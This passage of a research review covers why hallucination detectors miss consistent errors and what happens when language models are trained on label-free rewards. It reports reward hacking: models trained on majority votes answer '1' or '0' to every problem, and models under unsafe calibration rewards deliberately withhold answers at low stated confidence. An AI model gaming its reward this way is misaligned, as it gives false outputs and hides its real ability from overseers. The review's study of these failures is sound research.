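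They then tested four kinds of detector: the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, P(True), semantic entropy over ten samples, and a probe on the model's hidden states. Each detector had to separate correct answers from self-consistent errors in one test and from inconsistent errors in another, with equal numbers of errors in both. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Detector | SciQ, self-consistent errors | SciQ, inconsistent errors | TriviaQA, self-consistent errors | TriviaQA, inconsistent errors |
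|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-12B showed the same pattern. Across the four models and both question sets, semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors and between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent ones.

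An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rate errors as less suspect than correct answers. This can happen because a model's correct answers vary a little, while its self-consistent errors don't vary at all. Suppose all self-consistent errors and 92% of correct answers have zero entropy. A random error then ties with a random correct answer 92% of the time, and each tie counts as half a success. In the other 8% of pairs, the correct answer looks more suspect, so the AUROC is 0.46. Values slightly above 0.5 are possible if the ten samples used for scoring include an answer that didn't appear among the 15.

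Semantic entropy fails partly by definition, since Tan and colleagues picked these errors for their lack of variation. The results for the other detectors are more informative because those detectors were not used to select the errors. On self-consistent errors, AUROC fell by 0.15 to 0.23 for token probability and by 0.09 to 0.15 for P(True). So when a model keeps repeating a wrong answer, it also tends to give that answer a high probability and to judge it true.

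Tan and colleagues also counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. A detector can therefore look worse as models improve, because its AUROC for a mixture of errors is the average of its AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how common each kind is. Based on the SciQ figures, semantic entropy would have an AUROC of about 0.75 for a model that makes 30 self-consistent and 70 inconsistent errors. If a larger model made the same 30 self-consistent errors but only 30 inconsistent ones, the AUROC would fall to 0.67. The filter would catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, even though it let through no more than before.

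Newer likelihood scores have the same weakness. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) score an answer by combining the model's average and highest uncertainty about the next token. On eight question sets with Llama-3-8B, their score had AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.79. They acknowledge that when a model gives a false answer with high probability, the token entropies look the same as for a true answer.

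### Why chat models are often certain and wrong

All nine models in that count were chat versions, and the training that turns a base model into a chat model seems to cause many of their most certain errors. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their base models. They used 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which covers famous and obscure subjects. They scored each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which is 1 divided by the perplexity. They then counted the answers that scored at least 0.95, which amounts to a truth filter with a perplexity limit of about 1.05. The table shows how many of the answers that pass this filter are wrong.

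| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 of 2,475 (3.9%) | 1,366 of 5,499 (24.8%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 of 1,935 (2.6%) | 1,768 of 6,908 (25.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 of 1,444 (2.6%) | 596 of 5,592 (10.7%) |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 of 1,746 (3.2%) | 560 of 5,326 (10.5%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 of 2,831 (3.7%) | 2,061 of 8,788 (23.5%) |

The chat versions made 10 to 35 times as many high-certainty errors. When Huang and colleagues drew ten more answers to each question where a chat model had made such an error, the model kept giving the same false answer in 68.4% of cases. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for chat models.

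The size of the increase depends on the set-up. In a second comparison on the same questions, the increase for Qwen3-8B was tenfold rather than 35-fold. Part of the increase also came from the chat format, but when both versions received the same plain prompts, the chat versions still made 4 to 14 times as many high-certainty errors as the base versions.

Huang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining increase to preference training, in which a model is trained on pairs of answers to favour the one people preferred. The training loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' probabilities widens, even if the model has no information about the subject. Capping this gap reduced high-certainty errors in Mistral-7B by 2.4% after one pass through the training data and by 35.3% after eight, compared with uncapped training of the same length. Filtering the answers afterwards helped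 little. With Llama-3-8B, an entropy threshold that kept 97% of the correct answers removed only 4.8% of the high-certainty errors.

On PopQA, these errors were most common for fairly obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month. Few people write about such subjects, so most of these errors are probably not imitative falsehoods. A filter can therefore pass confident inventions about little-known subjects as well as popular myths.

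Reasoning before answering also makes a model's errors more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) used two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, and drew eight answers to each problem in five benchmarks. In all ten combinations of model and benchmark, reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. For the 8-billion-parameter model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, that chance rose from 38% to 51%.

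Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which the models got fewer than half of their answers right, from 37% to 14% on average. Agreement remained a good sign of correctness on the 500 mathematics problems, with an AUROC of 0.92 for the smaller model when it reasoned and 0.95 when it did not. A filter would probably pass fewer errors from a model that reasons, even though agreement is slightly worse at detecting them.

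Large commercial models can be consistently wrong too, at least on hard questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people on a graduate course drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. In 77% of cases, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. In a smaller test, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of questions and was wrong on 36% of those.

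Some of this agreement came from the order of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer fell from 50% to 29%, although the size of the drop is uncertain because the sample is so small. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that greater self-consistency went with greater vulnerability to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after accounting for benchmark performance.

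### Wrong answers and admissions of ignorance

The answer "I don't know" makes no false claim, so a truth filter should not reject it. But if a study counts such answers as errors, a detector can score well by flagging them. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 first authors in hallucination research. Of these, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

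Kim and colleagues sort wrong answers by rewording the question. They used up to 30 wordings, several instructions and five sampling settings, and defined three categories:

- **Semantic illusion:** at least one version of the question gets a correct answer. The name comes from an experiment in which people readily say that Moses took two animals of each kind on the ark, although they know that it was Noah.
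- **Expressed uncertainty:** no version gets a correct answer, but in at least one the model says that it doesn't know or is unsure.
- **Confabulation:** every version gets a wrong answer, and the model never expresses doubt.

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for wrong answers that change arbitrarily, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning here. Kim and colleagues' confabulations are closer to Tan and colleagues' self-consistent errors, but not identical to them. Tan and colleagues resampled answers to a single wording, so some of their self-consistent errors might disappear if the question were phrased differently. A confabulation in Kim and colleagues' sense can also be a different wrong answer each time.

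The researchers tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. At first, 62% of wrong answers were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and only 2% were expressed uncertainty. When they added an instruction inviting the models to answer "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. So with that instruction, the models expressed uncertainty on most of the questions they always got wrong.

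Seven of the methods detect errors by estimating uncertainty. The table gives the average share of each category that they missed.

| Categories defined | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty | Confabulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 35.6% | 22.9% | 34.2% |
| With the instruction | 35.9% | 30.8% | 50.4% |

These methods received only the original question, so the instruction changed how errors were categorized but not the methods' input. Under both definitions, they caught expressed uncertainty most often and gave it their highest average score. They also caught about two-thirds of semantic illusions, so they detect more than admissions of ignorance. But they missed half of the errors that remained confabulations even when the model was allowed to say it didn't know. This figure is imprecise because the category is small and results varied widely between methods.

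Methods that use the model's hidden states detected confabulations better than methods that use its wording, much as the probes did better on self-consistent errors. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) studied how answers change between prompts and concluded more generally that detectors measure consistency rather than correctness.

### Does a second model help?

Tan and colleagues' remedy is to add a second model's reading of the answer. They give the question and the first model's answer to another model, train a probe on its hidden states, and combine the two probes:

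combined score = (1 − λ) × score from first model + λ × score from second model

They choose λ, a weight between 0 and 1, on separate examples. Adding Qwen2.5-14B raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ. The gain ranged from 0.01 to 0.08 across the four models and both question sets, and from 0.05 to 0.10 when the probes were trained on the other question set.

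Much of the benefit seems to come from using a stronger model. The probe on Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.825 on that model's self-consistent errors on SciQ. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised this to 0.836 with a Qwen model and 0.845 with a Llama model. Adding Llama-3.1-70B raised it to 0.879, and adding Qwen2.5-72B raised it to 0.869. With Qwen2.5-72B the best value of λ was 1, which means ignoring the first model's hidden states.

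Tan and colleagues expected a second model to help because different models seldom share self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This figure covers one pair of models in one direction, and Llama was five times larger, so it probably knew more of the answers.

Models' errors can overlap much more when there are fewer ways to be wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases, compared with about 5 expected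 by chance.

When two models judge the same false statement, they share an error if both accept it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied this case with 15 open models from five families. If the models accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false statements that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

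Suppose each model accepts 20% of false statements. If their errors were independent, 4% of false statements would pass both models. With a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% pass both, and reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that share only to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers the share from 9.8% to 4.2%. In this example, a more accurate second model helps more than a more independent one.

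Gorbett and colleagues trained probes on models' hidden states and found that pairing probes from different model families, rather than the same family, barely changed the share of false statements that both accepted. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false statements that both accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type, the share was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% against 8.4%. On average, the less accurate probe in a pair exposed only about 40% of the other's errors.

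*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also found little benefit from mixing model families. When small models estimated quantities, their errors correlated at about 0.65 once extreme errors had less influence. Models from the same family did not make clearly more similar errors than models from different families.

Shared training data could make this overlap grow, although none of these studies followed it over time. Gorbett and colleagues cite earlier work in which more capable models made more correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests overlapping training data as one reason the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Those figures probably overstate the problem. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so even unrelated forecasts would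 have correlated errors.

Some shared errors can be found without knowing which statements are true. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and that it is smaller. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. The contradictions alone were enough to prove that at least 2% to 11% were false. The test can't find the remaining errors, where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

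## What happens when a model is trained to raise its own likelihood score?

Reinforcement learning for reasoning normally needs an answer key so that the trainer can reward correct solutions. Answer keys cost money, and nobody has one for the hardest problems, so in 2025 several research groups replaced the key with a likelihood score computed from the model being trained. Although they wanted to improve reasoning rather than study truth filters, their experiments are the most direct test of whether optimising a likelihood score makes a model more truthful, because they kept the true answers for comparison.

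### Why certainty earns the highest reward

A majority-vote reward is computed from several sampled solutions to one problem. The most common final answer becomes the label, and each solution gets a reward of 1 if it ends in that answer and 0 otherwise. The average reward is the share of samples with that answer, so it reaches its maximum of 1 when they all agree.

A low-entropy reward increases as the entropy of the model's own probabilities falls, and that entropy reaches 0 only when one option has probability 1.

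Self-certainty measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from being equal. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compute it as the KL divergence between a uniform distribution and the model's own, averaged over the tokens of the response. For one token and a vocabulary of V tokens, this is

self-certainty = −log V − (1/V) × Σ log pⱼ

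The score is 0 when all tokens are equally likely. It rises without limit as the model puts nearly all the probability on one token and pushes the rest towards zero.

The truth plays no part in any of these rewards. If the right and wrong answers exchange probabilities, all three stay the same.

### How a wrong answer takes over

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a problem 50% of the time, the correct answer 30% of the time, and other answers the remaining 20%. Suppose also that each update doubles the weight of the majority answer and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Real algorithms take smaller and noisier steps, but in the same direction. The table groups the other answers into a single option and shows entropy and self-certainty over the three options.

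| Updates | Wrong answer (also the average vote reward) | Correct answer | Other answers | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 1.29 |

All three scores improve at every step while accuracy falls from 30% to 4%. A semantic entropy filter with a cut-off of 0.5 would reject the wrong answer before training but accept it from the third update on, because by then the model gives that answer consistently.

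In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) state the general result as a proposition about model collapse. If training maximises a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer to a given prompt converges to 1, which is reward hacking if that answer is wrong. They also point out that a model could earn the reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem.

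The KL penalty barely helps here, because the wrong answer was already likely. Raising its probability from 0.5 to 1 gives a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. With a penalty coefficient of 0.001, a value used in one of the experiments below, the penalty is only 0.0007, while the average reward rises by 0.5. Even with a coefficient of 0.5, the best policy would still give the wrong answer 88% of the time.

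If the correct answer had started at a probability of 0.5, by the same arithmetic four updates would have raised accuracy to 94%. On each problem, majority-vote training makes the model give only its most common answer, which helps if the model is usually right on that problem and harms it if it is usually wrong.

### Early gains, then the same answer to everything

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran this kind of training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. At each step they took 16 problems, sampled 32 solutions to each, and rewarded solutions whose answer matched the majority answer. For comparison, they also trained a version using true labels. They tested both on three sets of competition problems outside the training data.

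They trained on three collections: 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset, 919 older problems from the American AIME competition, and DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems. At its best, majority-vote training roughly doubled the model's accuracy with each collection. With MATH and AIME, it essentially matched the peak accuracy of true-label training. With DAPO, accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with true labels, and reached about 75% of the final true-label performance.

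After about 400 to 600 steps on DAPO, accuracy on the test problems began to fall. The majority-vote reward jumped at the same time, as did the KL divergence from the original model, while the true-label version kept improving slowly. By step 1,200, the model was answering 1 to every problem, surrounded by unrelated words and symbols. Its whole response to a question about how many perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5 was the word "espionage", a dash and the answer 1. (There are eight.)

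Performance also collapsed when training on MATH went beyond two passes through the data. In a repeat with Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model without special training in reasoning, performance was stable on MATH, was mixed on AIME and collapsed on DAPO.

The model probably learns to give the same answer every time because training keeps supplying new problems. It can't memorise an answer to a problem it has never seen, but it can learn to answer 1 whatever the problem. Shafayat and colleagues got a different result when they trained a model on just the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME and tested it on the same problems. For nearly every problem, the model's samples converged on one answer, and its accuracy stayed high. Once all samples for a problem agree, they earn the same reward, so training has nothing left to reinforce. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that this kept training on the small set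 stable.

Rahman and colleagues found similar failures with other models and subjects. They trained models on 1,024 problems with majority-vote and self-certainty rewards. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Majority voting helped only the mathematics-specialised Qwen models, on mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science before collapsing after about 500 steps.

At step 846, that model could still work out correct answers, but it had learned to submit 0 for everything, which earned the full reward. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. When asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the correct formula, τ₀/k, but again answered 0.

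These outputs are false and earn a perfect score, but they are hardly persuasive. A separate language model would probably assign the "espionage" response a very low probability, so a perplexity filter might reject it even though an agreement filter accepts it. In the sugar example, the reasoning reads well, but anyone who compares it with the final answer will notice the contradiction. The AIME experiment may have produced more convincing errors, because training there reinforced whatever reasoning led to the majority answer, even when that answer was wrong. But Shafayat and colleagues did not examine those errors separately.

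### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Majority-vote training sometimes makes a model more accurate than its initial majority votes. This could not happen if each problem taught the model only that problem's majority answer. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain the improvement by looking at whole batches of problems.

Every problem in a batch contributes to the same parameter update. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore has little effect by itself, but errors from many problems can add up if they push the parameters in the same direction.

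Wilson and colleagues express this with a quantity they call misdirection, which is the part of the majority-vote update at right angles to the true-label update, divided by the length of the true-label update. If the errors and the true-label contributions are equally large on average,

misdirection² = ε × (1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ)

Here B is the number of problems, ε is the share with a wrong majority, ρₑ measures how far the errors from different problems point the same way, and ρ measures the same for the true-label contributions. Suppose half the majorities are wrong and ρ is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated (ρₑ = 0), misdirection is 0.29 with 256 problems and 0.08 with 4,096. If ρₑ is also 0.02, misdirection is 0.54 with 256 problems and still 0.50 with 4,096, because larger batches can't average out a shared error.

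Wilson and colleagues measured these directions in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and found that the errors from majority votes had almost nothing in common. They also corrupted true labels, once at random and once with a fixed rule that marked the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. The table shows how closely each reward's average update matched the true-label update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. Estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.

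| Reward | Responses scored wrongly | Cosine with true-label update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True labels with random errors | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True labels with fixed-rule errors | 9.7% | 0.77 |
| True labels with fixed-rule errors | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True labels with fixed-rule errors | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Self-certainty | – | 0.90 |
| Self-certainty, adjusted for response length | – | 0.97 |

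Self-certainty did worse than majority voting because it scores confident responses higher on every problem, so its errors share a direction. On two Llama models, its cosine after the length adjustment was only 0.76 to 0.79.

In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems that also had at least one correct sample. The update from the majority votes still raised the expected accuracy on 82% of them, because of the other problems in the batch. Training also helped on new problems. On 66 difficult ones where the original model's majority answer was wrong, 20 steps of training corrected 13, or about 20%. Drawing new samples without further training corrected only about 7% of wrong majority answers.

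Rahman and colleagues provide some independent support. They replaced some of the true labels with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science when 70% of the labels were wrong, but Llama models got worse once half were wrong.

However, similar updates at each step did not lead to equally good models. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps and tested it on 500 mathematics problems. Training with majority votes raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 percentage points, compared with 26.2 for training with true labels. It raised the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 by 2.6 points, compared with 9.9. Majority-vote training therefore achieved about 90% of the true-label gain in single answers but only about a quarter of the gain in majority answers, which means it mostly taught the model to give its usual answer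 more often.

The model's most common answer was sometimes wrong, and training reinforced it anyway. The gap between the average vote reward and actual accuracy on the training problems grew from 9 to 15 percentage points under majority-vote training, but stayed at 9 to 10 points under true-label training. This is better evidence about a truth filter than the collapsed models are, because this model was still solving problems and improving overall, and the filter would have overestimated its progress.

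Training can make agreement among samples less informative about correctness, even when the reward is based on true labels. In the true-label run, the majority answer's average share of the samples rose from 38% to 55% over 26 steps. The majority answer was correct on 34% of problems at the first step and 37% at the last, although each step used different problems. A filter threshold set before training would therefore need rechecking afterwards.

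Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to fail where many problems share an error, such as a widely held misconception. None of the mathematics experiments tests this. A model trained by majority vote on questions about health myths might learn to repeat popular beliefs in general, because each question would push it the same way. Wilson and colleagues also trained for only 26 steps, stopping long before the point where Shafayat and colleagues saw collapse.

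### Ways to delay or prevent collapse

The simplest precaution is to stop training before accuracy falls. In the DAPO experiment, accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so a small set of problems with known answers could show when to stop. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO for this purpose, and the model they selected was close to its peak accuracy on the other tests. This method requires some true labels. A sudden jump in the reward or the KL divergence also signals collapse, but the slower strengthening of wrong answers that Wilson and colleagues measured may not cause such a jump.

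Training only on easy problems also helped. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of DAPO on which the model's samples agreed most, which can be selected without an answer key. They saw no collapse in three passes through this subset, and the results were comparable to those from training with true labels on all of DAPO. The reward quickly levelled off at about 0.9, so the model had little to gain by gaming it. They caution that longer training could still cause collapse.

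A third method is to compute the majority answers once, with the original model, and keep them fixed. A model that answers 1 to everything then gets very little reward, because few of the fixed labels are 1. Shafayat and colleagues found that this kept training stable and performed about as well as updating the labels. Wilson and colleagues' results were less favourable to fixed labels, which gave only 63% of the true-label update at step 20 of their run, compared with 98% for current majority votes. The two results are compatible, since smaller steps in roughly the right direction can still produce a good model. But fixed labels also keep rewarding any mistakes the original model made consistently.

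*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) takes the labels from a different source. One version rephrases each question and uses the majority answer to one wording as the label for the other. A second uses labels from a teacher model whose parameters are a slowly moving average of those of the model in training. A third combines the two. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on MATH.

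| Training reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| True labels | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |
| Self-certainty | 80.2 | 80.7 | 50.8 | 15.7 |
| Low entropy | 80.2 | 87.2 | 49.5 | 15.6 |
| Majority vote | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| Rephrased questions | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 |
| Slow teacher | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 | 14.5 |
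| Both | 81.4 | 91.0 | 54.1 | 13.3 |

Every reward, including self-certainty and low entropy, produced large gains. The new versions did best among the label-free methods on the first three tests and worst on AIME. Their main advantage was that they did not collapse during training, unlike the simpler rewards, which often did. In the collapses the researchers describe, entropy and self-certainty rewards led to repetitive strings, while majority votes led to a consistent wrong answer.

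Rephrasing makes it harder to earn a reward with an answer that depends on the exact wording, but it can't remove a mistake that the model makes in every wording. In the experiments by Kim, Gal and colleagues described earlier, about a third of the models' initial wrong answers were to questions they got wrong in every wording. A slow teacher has a similar limit, because it starts with the same errors as its student.

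CoVo, a method from Zhang, Yao and colleagues, bases its reward on the reasoning as well as the final answer. It stops a solution at several points and computes how likely each of the sampled final answers is from there. When a solution is correct, its own final answer tends to be the most likely one from early on, while in wrong solutions the most likely answer tends to keep changing. On general-knowledge questions, a partial solution's own final answer was the most likely one 82% of the time when it was correct and 24% when it was wrong. After training on this reward, Qwen2.5-3B scored 68.2% on MATH-500, compared with 67.8% for majority voting and 67.4% for one method that used true labels. The reward also stayed accurate for longer than majority votes did. But a model could still maximise the consistency part of the reward by settling on a wrong answer at the start and keeping to it. CoVo's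 bonus for unusual reasoning partly counteracts this.

The training a model gets before reinforcement learning also matters. Rahman and colleagues first trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 43,500 worked solutions with written-out reasoning. Majority-vote training then improved the model, and helped more if it had also been trained on 52 billion extra tokens of mathematical text. Training it on the same problems without the reasoning didn't work. They argue that a model can learn from weak rewards when its reasoning supports its answers.

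Outside evidence can correct a vote that the model would otherwise get wrong. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) trains models that search for information, and multiplies each answer's share of the votes by exp(η × r), where r measures how well the search results support the answer and η sets how much that support counts. In the worked example, the wrong answer has a share of 0.5 and the correct one 0.3. If η is 1 and the support is 0.2 for the wrong answer and 0.8 for the correct one, the weights become 0.61 and 0.67, so the correct answer wins. Misleading search results could strengthen the wrong answer instead.

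### When the model states its own confidence

Some researchers reward a model for stating how confident it is, as well as for being correct. Unlike the label-free rewards, these rewards need true labels during training, but a model can still game them. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes "confidence reward hacking", in which a model may deliberately answer wrongly, or decline to answer, and state a very low confidence. The stated confidence is then well calibrated, but the model has withheld a guess that might have been right.

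Suppose the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being correct. The table compares the average reward if the model gives that guess and states an honest confidence of 0.3 with the reward if it gives no answer, which counts as wrong, and states a confidence near 0. In the formulas, c is the stated confidence.

| Reward | If correct | If wrong | Honest guess | Withheld guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
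| Log loss | log c | log(1 − c) | −0.61 | 0 |
| Brier score | −(1 − c)² | −c² | −0.21 | 0 |
| Correctness plus double Brier score | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | −0.12 | 0 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | 0.09 | 0 |

The first three rewards favor withholding the guess. The third does so when the chance of being correct is below 50%, so the hacking is selective and the model still answers the questions it finds easy. Under the last reward, an honest guess with a chance p of being correct receives p² on average, so the model increases its expected reward by making any guess and by improving it.

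Tan and colleagues work out when a reward is safe from this. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. The reward is safe if

f′(c) / (c − 1) = g′(c) / c ≤ 0

for every confidence c, and if a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when the confidence is close to zero. The first condition makes honest confidence the best choice, and the second makes it worth trying to be correct. Doubling the Brier score breaks the second condition, because a correct answer given with almost no confidence earns about −1 and a wrong one about 0. In training experiments on question answering and mathematics, Tan and colleagues found that models did learn to withhold guesses under unsafe rewards, while safe rewards resisted this.

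This kind of hacking mainly makes a truth filter lose useful answers. A filter that uses the stated confidence would reject the withheld guesses, so it would not let them through as true.

Safe rewards still depend on a reliable check of correctness. If the trainer replaced the true labels with majority votes, the last reward in the table would average q², where q is the chance that an answer matches the majority. The model could then get the maximum reward by giving the same false answer every time and stating a confidence close to 100%.

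## Do human raters, model judges and fact-checkers fail in the same way?

Developers can also get training signals from outside the model, by paying people to rate its answers, having another language model rate them, or running a program that looks up each claim. None of these evaluators explicitly computes a likelihood, but familiar-sounding text can still influence people and language models. The evaluators also differ in what they can check, which affects what a model learns from them.

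### Model judges overrate predictable text

A model judge is a language model that reads a text and gives it a score, or picks the better of two texts. Its verdict is a prediction of the next token, and it comes from the same network that assigns probabilities to the text itself. Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether those probabilities affect the verdict. They define likelihood bias as a tendency to overrate texts with a high likelihood and underrate texts with a low one, compared with human ratings. They measured it as follows:

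1. Compute the log-probability that the model gives to the text, given the task and the input.
2. Rescale the judge's scores and the human scores to the same mean and range, and subtract the human score from the judge's. A positive result means that the judge overrates the text.
3. Compute the rank correlation between these two quantities over all the texts.

The bias score is 1 if the judge's error (positive when it overrates a text) always rises with the text's likelihood, 0 if the two are unrelated, and −1 if the error always falls as likelihood rises. Suppose a judge's errors on four texts, ordered from least to most likely, are −0.5, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.6 points. The errors have ranks 1, 3, 2 and 4, so the bias score is 0.8.

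Ohi and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and Llama2-13B as judges. One task was to rate English sentences generated from structured data. People had already rated the same sentences on five criteria. OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities the researchers needed for GPT-3.5, so they used Llama's as an approximation.

| Criterion | Bias score, GPT-3.5 | Bias score, Llama2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.26 | 0.20 |
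| Text structure | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Correctness | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Data coverage | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Relevance | 0.43 | 0.28 |

Both judges overrated predictable text on every criterion. The bias was largest for relevance and data coverage, where the judge has to compare the sentence with the data. The correctness row matters most for a truth filter, because there the judges rewarded predictable wording when asked about facts. However, correlations of this size leave most of the variation in the judges' errors unexplained. Text length may also account for part of the correlations, since Ohi and colleagues did not normalise log-probabilities for length.

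The bias can be partly corrected. Ohi and colleagues put eight of the most biased examples in the judge's prompt, together with their human scores. Across all five criteria, this reduced Llama's bias score from 0.17 to 0.02, but GPT-3.5's only from 0.38 to 0.32. GPT-3.5's correlation with human ratings improved more clearly, from 0.48 to 0.58.

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found a similar pattern in GPT-4 and called it familiarity bias. They took 1,600 summaries of news articles that experts had rated from 1 to 5, computed each summary's perplexity with an older OpenAI model, and averaged the perplexities of summaries with the same rating.

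| Quality rated | GPT-4, rated 2 | GPT-4, rated 5 | Experts, rated 2 | Experts, rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 8.15 | 5.34 | 6.80 | 6.36 |
| Consistency with the article | 7.61 | 6.06 | 7.42 | 6.43 |
| Fluency | 7.45 | 6.01 | 7.71 | 6.39 |
| Relevance | 7.53 | 5.51 | 7.14 | 6.26 |

The experts also gave their top ratings to more predictable summaries. For fluency, the difference in perplexity between the summaries they rated low and high was nearly as large as GPT-4's, perhaps because good prose is easier to predict. For coherence, GPT-4's difference was about six times as large as the experts'. For consistency, the closest of the four criteria to a test of truth, it was about one and a half times as large. GPT-4's ratings also varied with the predictability of the original article. The summaries it rated 5 for coherence came from articles with an average perplexity of 6.51,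 compared with 8.32 for those it rated 2. For the experts, the two averages were almost equal.

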